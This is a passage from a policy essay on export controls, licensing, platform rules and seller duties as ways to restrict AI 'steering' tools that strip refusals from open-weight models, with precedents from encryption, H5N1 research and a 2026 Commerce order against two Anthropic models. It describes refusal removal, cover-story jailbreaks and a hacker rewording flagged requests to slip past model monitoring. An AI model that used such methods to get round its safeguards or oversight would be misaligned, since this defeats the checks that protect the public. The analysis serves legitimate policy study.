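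The United States published its version in the Federal Register in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. The rule would have covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in networks. Officials would have refused licences by default for anything with "zero-day" capability, the ability to exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

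Security researchers objected that defenders use the same tools and knowledge as attackers. In one of almost 300 comments on the proposed US rules, Sergey Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, told the government that the language was "overbroad, vague" and would damage American defensive companies and researchers. The digital rights group EFF (2015) complained that the proposal went much further than the British rules and could cover ordinary vulnerability reporting. Privacy International disagreed, arguing in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits or even their sale. When specialists read the same text this differently, a cautious researcher is likely to ask a lawyer or stay quiet, so the vagueness was itself harmful.

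Officials largely accepted the criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts that the United States abandoned the proposal and renegotiated with the other Wassenaar countries. In December 2017 the countries narrowed the software and hardware entries to "command and control" tools. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only provide basic software updates.

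The American rule took effect in January 2022, eight years after the original agreement. A broad exception lets companies export to most destinations without a licence. The exception excludes many government customers and some private ones in countries of concern. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. The rule does not cover software and technology that meet the EAR's definition of "published".

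A steering rule modelled on this one would not cover papers, IBM's libraries or Heretic, because all of them are public. It could still cover a company that privately sold a refusal-removal tool to a foreign government. The episode therefore supports free publication of methods and some downstream control of sales. It also suggests that bad rules can be stopped, since the 2015 proposal never took effect. But the security industry was large enough to send hundreds of comments, and steering researchers might not be able to send as many.

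### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

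The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reports that the request was not binding. Paul Keim, the board's chair, expected the details to come out eventually but hoped a delay would give vaccines and drugs a head start. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who legitimately needed them.

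The board reversed itself in March 2012, after the researchers revised and clarified their papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and the benefits would be slow to arrive. Both groups wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them, but none existed. The Scientist reports that the government accepted the recommendation in April and that both papers came out that year.

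The Dutch government went further and used export law against a scientific paper. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received one. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives six years in prison as the possible penalty for publishing without it. A court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier's employer already had the licence and so had nothing to contest, which left the main question open, as in Bernstein's case.

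The American rules that followed focused on which experiments the government would fund. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces them from a March 2012 policy, which required closer review of certain experiments with 15 pathogens and toxins, through a 2014 funding pause to a new review system in 2017. The health department reviewed only four proposals under that system in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded part of another and rejected one. Yet in a survey of 361 biosafety professionals, 63 said their institutions did research that might qualify for review. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the system missed most of the qualifying research.

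In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies and banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Microbiologists objected that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. On publication, the policy says only that journal editors "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. It also leaves most purely computational research alone.

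The H5N1 dispute offers some support for restriction, because scientists were willing to consider withholding details when the possible harm was a pandemic. But the biosecurity board that reviewed the research could separate the finding from the methods needed to reproduce it. With steering, a skilled reader can work out most of the method from the finding that one direction largely controls refusal. Withholding a finished program would be closer to what the board proposed.

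Funding rules would not work well for steering research either, because an experiment may need only a rented processor. Virologists need grants, secure laboratories and controlled samples, which give officials some leverage over their work.

### How much weight one episode can bear

A rough calculation shows how far the encryption record should move someone who is undecided. Suppose they start with even odds that governments cannot usefully restrict any easily copied method. If that is true, a record like the one from the 1990s is quite likely, say 90%. If it is false, such a mixed record might still be 50% likely, because some workable policies go badly. Their confidence should then rise to

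$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

People also remember the encryption controls partly because of how they ended, while secrecy that works attracts less attention. If this raises the 50% to 70%, their confidence should reach only about 56%. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be much more extreme for a single episode to settle the question.

Nuclear research is a precedent for secrecy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld important papers from 1940 onwards, and how the Atomic Energy Act later provided for government secrecy. The paper suggests that the Act could serve as a model for classifying sensitive AI research, but also notes that "atomic weapons required infrastructure". Editing a small language model requires no comparable infrastructure, so nuclear secrecy is a better precedent for controls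 on training the largest models than for controls on steering papers.

Officials can regulate companies that sell products more easily than individuals who post code, and this is the lesson from encryption that applies best to steering methods. That lesson doesn't depend on what the code does, and the intrusion-software rule had much the same result. Writing a rule that spares defenders is also hard in both cases. The harm from weakened products doesn't carry over to steering methods, and the long delay that American market power made possible probably doesn't either. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a single country requiring licenses for steering papers, but much weaker evidence against a narrow limit on ready-made refusal-removal tools.

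The closest test of that narrow limit in the 1990s was the State Department's decision to allow the printed code but control the disk. This worked badly because anyone could scan a book. A paper that describes a method without including the code would leave more work for the reader, though a capable AI coding assistant could now do much of it.

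## What the law now allows

American export law still treats printed code differently from electronic code, but only for encryption. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a book of encryption source code falls outside the rules, but the same code on a disk may fall within them. That distinction does not apply to steering software. As the rules stood in August 2026, anyone in the United States could post a steering paper or toolkit without asking the Commerce Department, and the department had no obvious way to stop them. But it could change the rules, and in June 2026 it moved quickly against two AI models whose weights were not public.

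### The published exclusion

The EAR don't apply to most technology and software that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, an item qualifies once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website or handing it out at a conference open to anyone interested is enough. AI Steerability 360 clearly qualifies because its licence lets anyone redistribute it, and Heretic seems to qualify too. The rule contains no test of what the software can do, so it treats a tool for removing refusals the same as one for changing a chatbot's tone.

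BIS has made two exceptions. People who publish encryption code must still meet certain conditions, and under a 2020 amendment BIS still controls some files for making guns. The gun exception covers files posted online that someone could load straight into a machine tool or a 3D printer. It is probably the closest existing model for a narrow rule on steering, because it separates files that a machine can use from explanations that a person has to work through. IBM's refusal vector for Hermes 2 Pro would count as a file that a machine can use.

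A similar exception for steering software would make it "subject to the EAR", but exporters would need a licence only if another part of the rules required one. Most software that BIS has not listed needs no licence for most destinations, so BIS would also have to list steering software to restrict its export to those places. It could do this quickly by using its temporary categories for items it hasn't finished classifying.

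The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, gives BIS broad discretion. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the act's definition of dual-use covers civilian items that also have military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law-enforcement applications. Refusal removal fits this definition more easily than the usual civil-and-military one, because police may use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks.

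But under the statute, officials must also consider how far foreign countries have developed an emerging technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. All three factors weigh against controlling public steering methods. Researchers abroad already publish them, American researchers would lose some of their work, and existing copies would remain available. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective for similar reasons. But she also finds that courts usually uphold agencies' export decisions, so a researcher who sued BIS for weighing the factors badly would probably lose.

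### Drafts, colleagues and unpublished code

The rules protect much of the sharing that researchers do before they publish. A scientist can send a manuscript or an algorithm to a foreign co-author, or to a journal's reviewers, if the aim is to make it public. A separate rule exempts technology and software that come out of "fundamental research". BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have agreed to restrict the results for proprietary or national security reasons.

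The exemption ends when the researchers decide to withhold code. That code is then subject to the EAR, including the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Object code is exempt, but this helps little with steering toolkits, which developers mostly distribute as source code.

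The table applies these rules to a researcher in the United States who has written a steering toolkit.

| What the researcher does | Subject to the EAR? | Licence needed today? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the paper and code on a public website | No | No |
| Sends a draft to a foreign co-author, intending to publish | No | No |
| Decides not to publish, then gives the code to a foreign colleague in the United States | Yes, as a deemed export | Usually not, because BIS has not listed such code |
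| Sells the unpublished code to a foreign company | Yes | Usually not, but it depends on the customer and the use |

The law therefore gives more freedom to a researcher who releases a risky tool to everyone than to one who shares it only with trusted colleagues. This is awkward for the restriction view, which favours limited sharing. The difference is mostly theoretical today, because sharing these tools privately rarely requires a licence. But if BIS listed refusal-removal software and kept the exclusion for published software, a researcher would need a licence to share the code privately with some foreign colleagues, yet could still post it publicly without one.

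Voluntary government review causes less trouble, because researchers who submit their work to it keep the exemption as long as they release the work in line with the review.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letters often come before a public rule. The department can send them without notice or a comment period, which makes them its fastest tool.

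A letter to someone who has already posted a steering toolkit would probably have no legal effect. The power the department used in June 2026 covers only items subject to the EAR, and a public toolkit isn't one. The recipient might still take the toolkit down, since a programmer without a lawyer may not want to dispute the letter with the federal government.

BIS can more easily control unpublished software. Suppose a company sells a refusal-removal program to clients abroad without publishing the code. BIS could restrict those sales by letter if it saw an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service would use the program. If the company then announced that it would publish the code, a court might have to decide whether publication would release it from the order. The text of the exclusion for published software seems to favour the company, but a judge might be reluctant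 to let it escape a national security order so easily.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The first American export control on AI models themselves did not cover open weights. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced controls on advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the weights got a new ECCN, 4E091. An ECCN is the export classification code that BIS gives each kind of item on its control list.

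The control covered the weights of the largest closed models but not methods for changing a model's behaviour. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, BIS reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", which left officials free to change their minds as open models improved. The control also exempted fine-tuned versions that used only a small share of the original model's training computation, which in practice meant almost all of them. Refusal removal takes very little computation, so modified copies of open models would also have stayed outside the control.

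In May 2025 the Trump administration said it was rescinding the rule because the rule would have stifled American innovation. But in August 2026 the EAR still contained part of its text, a provision on foreign-made model weights that refers to ECCN 4E091 and covers fine-tuned or otherwise modified weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's approach as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which fits the surviving text better than "rescission" does. Because part of the rule remains in the regulations, a later administration could probably revive it faster than it could write a new one.

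### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. Under the letter, the company needed a licence to export or transfer its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residency, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

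The reported reason is closely related to refusal removal. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Someone who used it could get the models' full help with finding unknown software flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Officials were worried about the method, but they restricted the models instead. They could do this because Anthropic ran both models on its own servers and could switch them off.

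Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. The Next Web (2026) described this as the only way the company could comply. A rule that barred only foreigners from having a toolkit could have the same effect on a code-sharing site. GitHub doesn't generally know the citizenship of people who download a public file, so it might remove the toolkit for everyone.

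The department then lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the whole order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July.

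### Objections to the order

The department cited a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited the rule on foreign military-intelligence services. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the department on this point, and thinks reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing a risk.

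A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS didn't already have it.

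The department's best argument is probably distillation. If a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train a copy, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, which skilled engineers can sometimes turn back into source code. BIS doesn't count showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to establish one in the past.

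The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion. That looks doubtful, since customers could use Fable 5 but not download or share it. The argument is much stronger for a steering toolkit or an open-weight model that the public can download and share.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the department in a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond ECRA. The complaint also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the President from using that Act to restrict "informational materials".

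No ruling in the case seems to have been reported. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Karn's and Bernstein's encryption cases ended that way. If this one does too, the department will have restricted access to a hosted model for 18 days without a court deciding whether it had the power to do so.

### What the order could not reach

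The order had no effect on Chinese open models. Axios was reporting on hackers' interest in GLM-5.2 that month, so the model was already available. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after the withdrawal.

Chinese developers must have started training both models well before the order, so these dates don't show that it helped them. GLM-5.2 was also less capable than the best closed models, so someone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could not simply switch to it. But the timing does show how little the order depended on which other models were available. For 18 days, a hospital in Ohio could not use Fable 5 under any conditions, while a criminal could download and edit GLM-5.2. A Lawfare commentary cited the episode as further proof that denying rivals access to American models does not keep the United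 States ahead.

### Whether code and weights are speech

If BIS narrowed the published exclusion so that export controls covered steering software, the First Amendment would probably be the main obstacle. *Junger* remains a precedent that source code is protected speech, but it left open how much regulation that protection allows. The current debate is mostly about whether model weights are also protected, which people who agree about source code still dispute.

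Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine, since people learn little from reading billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also argues that when ChatGPT offers an opinion that its user and everyone at OpenAI would reject, it is hard to say which human is speaking to whom. It accepts, however, that some laws on AI systems could be unconstitutional.

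On the other side, another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expression itself, and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Laws restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to prove a compelling need and restrict no more than necessary. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, focuses more on consequences, arguing that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what a model may produce. Weidmann makes a similar complaint about refusals, but objects to companies making that decision.

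Rozenshtein's distinction seems the more persuasive one for weights, but it helps people who publish steering methods. A paper is plainly speech. A toolkit is source code, which other researchers read to check and extend the method, although a court could still consider what the code does when run. A modified model has the weakest claim to being speech, because it consists of weights and few people download it to study the numbers. This ranking suits the downstream view, since a rule on modified models would face a smaller constitutional problem than a rule on papers.

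A refusal vector is harder to classify. Like weights, it is a list of numbers for a machine to use, but for a model such as Llama 3.1 8B it has only 4,096 entries. An author could print them in a paper's appendix, and the EAR does not cover printed books and periodicals. A rule that controlled the file would then have the same weakness as the State Department's decision on Karn's disk.

Writing in October, Vagle (2026) accepts in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, because such a system would survive if the courts later decided that weights were protected. The majority in *Bernstein* faulted the encryption rules for vague standards and a lack of deadlines and judicial review. The June letter would also do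 badly by those measures, because it was secret, took effect without warning and gave little explanation. A similar letter to a researcher with an unpublished steering paper would look much more like a prior restraint than one to a company selling access to a model.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A steering toolkit that is already public is a poor chokepoint by this standard.

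Export controls are better suited to earlier and later stages. Before release, a developer's weights are unpublished and in a known place, and if the developer is American, the weights are subject to the EAR. After release, some misusers will need a company to run a large model for them. If the June theory of access is right, BIS could perhaps send a letter to an American company that sells foreigners access to a modified model it has not published. If the theory is wrong, BIS would first need something like the Remote Access Security Act. The legality of using export law after release therefore depends partly on whether the theory is right, which the court may never decide in Legion's lawsuit.

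For now, the federal government isn't reviewing open-weight models before release either. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt from the resulting safety review and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. The voluntary review is therefore open to developers of closed models, who can still fix or withdraw a model after release, but exempts American developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw theirs.

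Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an industry campaign against restricting open models succeeded too well. Companies were responding to some officials' suggestions of export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The article agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. The criticism is fair, because a review before release would not stop anyone from publishing weights or steering methods, and it could include a test of how well a model's refusals survive editing.

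### Europe and China

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 treats public steering software much as American law does. Its control list exempts basic scientific research, as well as technology and software "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on passing it on. The public-domain exemption also covers encryption software, without the special conditions that apply in the United States. Member states can still require licences for some unlisted items, for example when they might contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

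These exemptions did not cover Fouchier's bird flu paper, because it was not yet public and the Dutch government did not accept that his methods counted as basic research. American rules more explicitly protect manuscripts submitted to journals. The controls applied to Fouchier's work because the EU's control list includes dangerous pathogens, but the list has no entry for steering methods.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods, and has no general exemption for published work. Some notices under the law do have one, such as a 2025 notice on rare-earth technology that exempted basic scientific research and technology already in the public domain. China also keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely, which includes a few kinds of AI, such as personalised recommendation. Chinese officials would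 therefore have more room than American ones to restrict a published toolkit. But they have so far let Z.ai and Moonshot AI release the weights of some of the world's most capable open models, so they seem unlikely to restrict steering software first.

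## The options for restricting steering methods, compared

Export law doesn't restrict published steering software, so any limits would have to come from a new rule or from voluntary restraint. Governments and companies have tried or proposed six approaches. A government could require a licence to publish, or require only notice. Authors could withhold or delay the parts that are easiest to misuse. Hosting sites could limit modified models, and the law could impose duties on firms that sell access to modified models. Developers could also build stronger protection into a model before releasing its weights.

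GLM-5.3 is a good test for all six options. Abliteration.ai announced a version without refusals about three days after the weights came out, and Anthropic's researchers got past the original model's refusals 64% of the time using only a cover story. An option that would have changed neither outcome needs some other benefit to justify the burden it imposes.

### A licence to publish

Under a licensing rule, a researcher would need official approval before publishing a steering paper or toolkit. The closest current proposal is about cryptography. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical flaws in some current internet encryption while testing its unreleased models. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the NSA is considering whether people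 in the AI industry should need a government security clearance for sensitive work of this kind. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

Security clearances license researchers rather than individual papers, but the effect on research is similar. The government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

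Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. His objection is stronger for steering than for codebreaking, because finding a refusal direction takes only a rented processor and simple arithmetic. Finding a new weakness in a cipher apparently took some of the most capable models in the world, which only a few companies have. So even if the NSA's rules work for cryptography, that wouldn't show that a licence would work for steering.

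A licence introduced now would come too late to have stopped Abliteration.ai, which could have worked from papers already in print. It would most burden the people who test defences, since both groups that exposed the weaknesses of ReFAT used Heretic. Officials could reduce that burden by copying the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure in the intrusion-software controls. The licence would also need clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review to have much chance in an American court. Even if a later government repealed it, the studies that researchers had abandoned in the meantime would be lost.

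### Notification without approval

The NSA is also considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed codebreaking. The mildest version would resemble the post-2000 rule for encryption source code, under which an author notified the government and then published.

But an agency that sees a result before publication can ask the author to delay publishing it, or can classify it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA already examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei says this is "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation over encryption. An informal review can become as binding as a licence requirement without any published standard for a developer to challenge. A notification rule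 for steering tools would therefore need to say that the author may publish after a fixed period, even if the agency objects.

With 30 days' notice, for example, CAISI or AISI could test a new tool against the main open models and warn developers still training their own. Copies already downloaded would stay as they were. The rule would also not cover anyone who kept their software private. A company that sells access to a finished model, as Abliteration.ai does, need not publish a toolkit and so might have nothing to report.

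Notification could provide evidence of how much each new tool adds to what a misuser can already do, which nobody has measured. An agency that tested every tool on the same models could at least find out which ones remove refusals better than earlier tools. Authors would have to send an email and might lose some anonymity. Hobbyists would often ignore the rule, as programmers ignored the encryption licences, and there would be little point in prosecuting them for it.

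### Withholding a method

The cryptography discoveries also led to the clearest recent case of researchers holding back. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

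Accounts differ on whether all three companies then paused. Reuters' sources said they did, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google almost at a standstill since November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

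Stopping research and withholding its results have very different drawbacks. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for withholding results without stopping research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems people rely on, because defenders need time to respond. But she thinks cryptography became strong through open attempts to break it, and that no one can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field doing well, though it isn't obvious that a research pause would hurt that company in particular.

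The reported delay from the pause supports her view. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up almost two thirds of the lead. But the 90 days refer to general ability, and Chinese progress in codebreaking could be faster or slower.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that it was right for government officials to decide "who sees what when". But he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, so his argument doesn't automatically extend to other AI research.

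Anthropic also showed that a laboratory can publish some results and withhold others. On 30 November it released findings about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser notes that the new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. Anthropic withheld weaknesses that affect cryptography people use today. This is a sensible division, and steering researchers could adopt a similar one by publishing the mathematics and measurements but withholding finished refusal vectors, edited models and code that handles the largest models. Brugere and colleagues already do part of this.

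One important difference is that withholding the encryption secret has a natural end. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and others are moving too. As they do, the secret loses much of its value to an attacker. Nobody can similarly update millions of downloaded models to refuse better, so a steering researcher who withholds code would need another reason to release it later, or would withhold it indefinitely.

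Voluntary withholding needs no enforcement, and an author can quickly reverse it. But it fails as soon as one capable person publishes anyway. Weidmann, who objects to model refusals on principle, would presumably have published Heretic even if other researchers had withheld their methods.

### Delaying the weights

Z.ai held back a model rather than a method. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company planned to use its two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners had early access. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks, but the results exceeded the company's expectations. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4, according to figures that the German AI news site KIberblick took from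 the model's documentation.

The hold did give some defenders a head start. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. But finding flaws is quicker than repairing every system that has them. As an illustration, suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable systems receive a repair every 30 days. The share still exposed after $t$ days is then

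$$0.5^{\,t/30}$$

which is 72% after two weeks and 12.5% after 90 days. On these assumptions, a two-week hold protects a little over a quarter of the systems at risk.

The delay did less to strengthen the model's refusals. In September, Anthropic tested the released version, which Z.ai had supposedly strengthened, and simple techniques still overcame its refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. A longer delay would have given defenders more time to repair their systems, but Z.ai competes with Moonshot AI and other developers who might not wait. A developer can end a delay at any time but cannot begin one after release.

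### Platform rules on modified models

Hugging Face already bans models designed for hacking, and its policy provides for "immediate action" against clear violations, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Another clause lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, so it could already restrict modified models without a new law. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that judging a model takes more analysis than judging static content, because the risk depends on how people develop and deploy the model.

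Hugging Face has so far been inconsistent about removing modified models. In early October 2026 it removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that another modified GLM-5.3 by the same creator was still on the site in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In the creator's own tests, that copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models also stayed up, including some openly advertised for attacks. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

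If the name made the difference, the creator can easily evade the policy by uploading the same weights under a blander one. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to avoid. Hugging Face could test each modified version of the most capable models with a standard set of harmful requests, and restrict those that refuse far less than the original. This would take computing time and would also restrict copies that researchers made to test defences. The site could give these researchers access after an identity check, which is stricter than ticking a box but much less demanding than a licence.

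Opinions differ on whether restrictions matter once weights are public. In a Tech Policy Press article on risk reviews, Mark MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that released weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people would still need a platform like Hugging Face or a large cloud company, both within reach of American law, and that a ban would push dangerous models into less convenient parts of the internet. Peng is probably right about a determined criminal, and MacCarthy is probably right about someone who would give up after a few failed searches.

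Security teams would lose little if they could still get access after a check. A wrongly removed model is also easy to restore, so errors here do less harm than errors in a licensing scheme.

### Duties on firms that sell access

A company that sells access to a modified model has customers, invoices and servers, so the law could require it to verify who its customers are, keep records and refuse certain requests. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 includes a limited version of this. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, the licence requires organisations that want to offer the model as a service to undergo a security review, but only if their annual revenue exceeds $10 billion. That threshold covers the largest cloud companies but excludes start-ups selling versions without refusals, which are the firms most likely to cause trouble.

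Requiring Abliteration.ai to keep records would be a bigger change than requiring it to refuse certain requests, since it already refuses some. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises "zero retention by default", which suggests that investigators might find nothing to examine after a crime. But the company already has some of the tools for tracking use, including audits and separate access keys for each project, so a duty to keep records would mostly require it to change a default.

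Monitoring has limits even at companies that take it seriously. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to help break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker reworded the request and stressed that the work was authorised. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems.

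His case is good evidence against relying on refusals or automated flags. It is weaker evidence against identity checks and records, which work by making a customer traceable. A seller that must verify a customer's employer can also judge a claim of authorised testing better than a model can. Companies that test networks for a living could pass such checks with modest effort, though independent researchers would find them harder.

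Duties on sellers work much better when combined with platform rules. In the earlier cost example, the imaginary fraudster could pay $300 for a hosted modified model, $450 to download one, $700 to keep prompting the original or $850 to use a toolkit. Removing only the downloads changes nothing, because the fraudster would choose the hosted model anyway. Removing only the hosted service raises the cost by $150, and removing both raises it by $400. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a regulator who tries one measure alone might wrongly conclude that neither works. The toolkit matters only if the hosted service and downloads are gone and prompting fails.

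Foreign sellers are the main gap in enforcement. A government could ask payment companies and cloud providers to stop serving them. Large models are also harder to transfer unnoticed than small ones.

### Stronger protection before release

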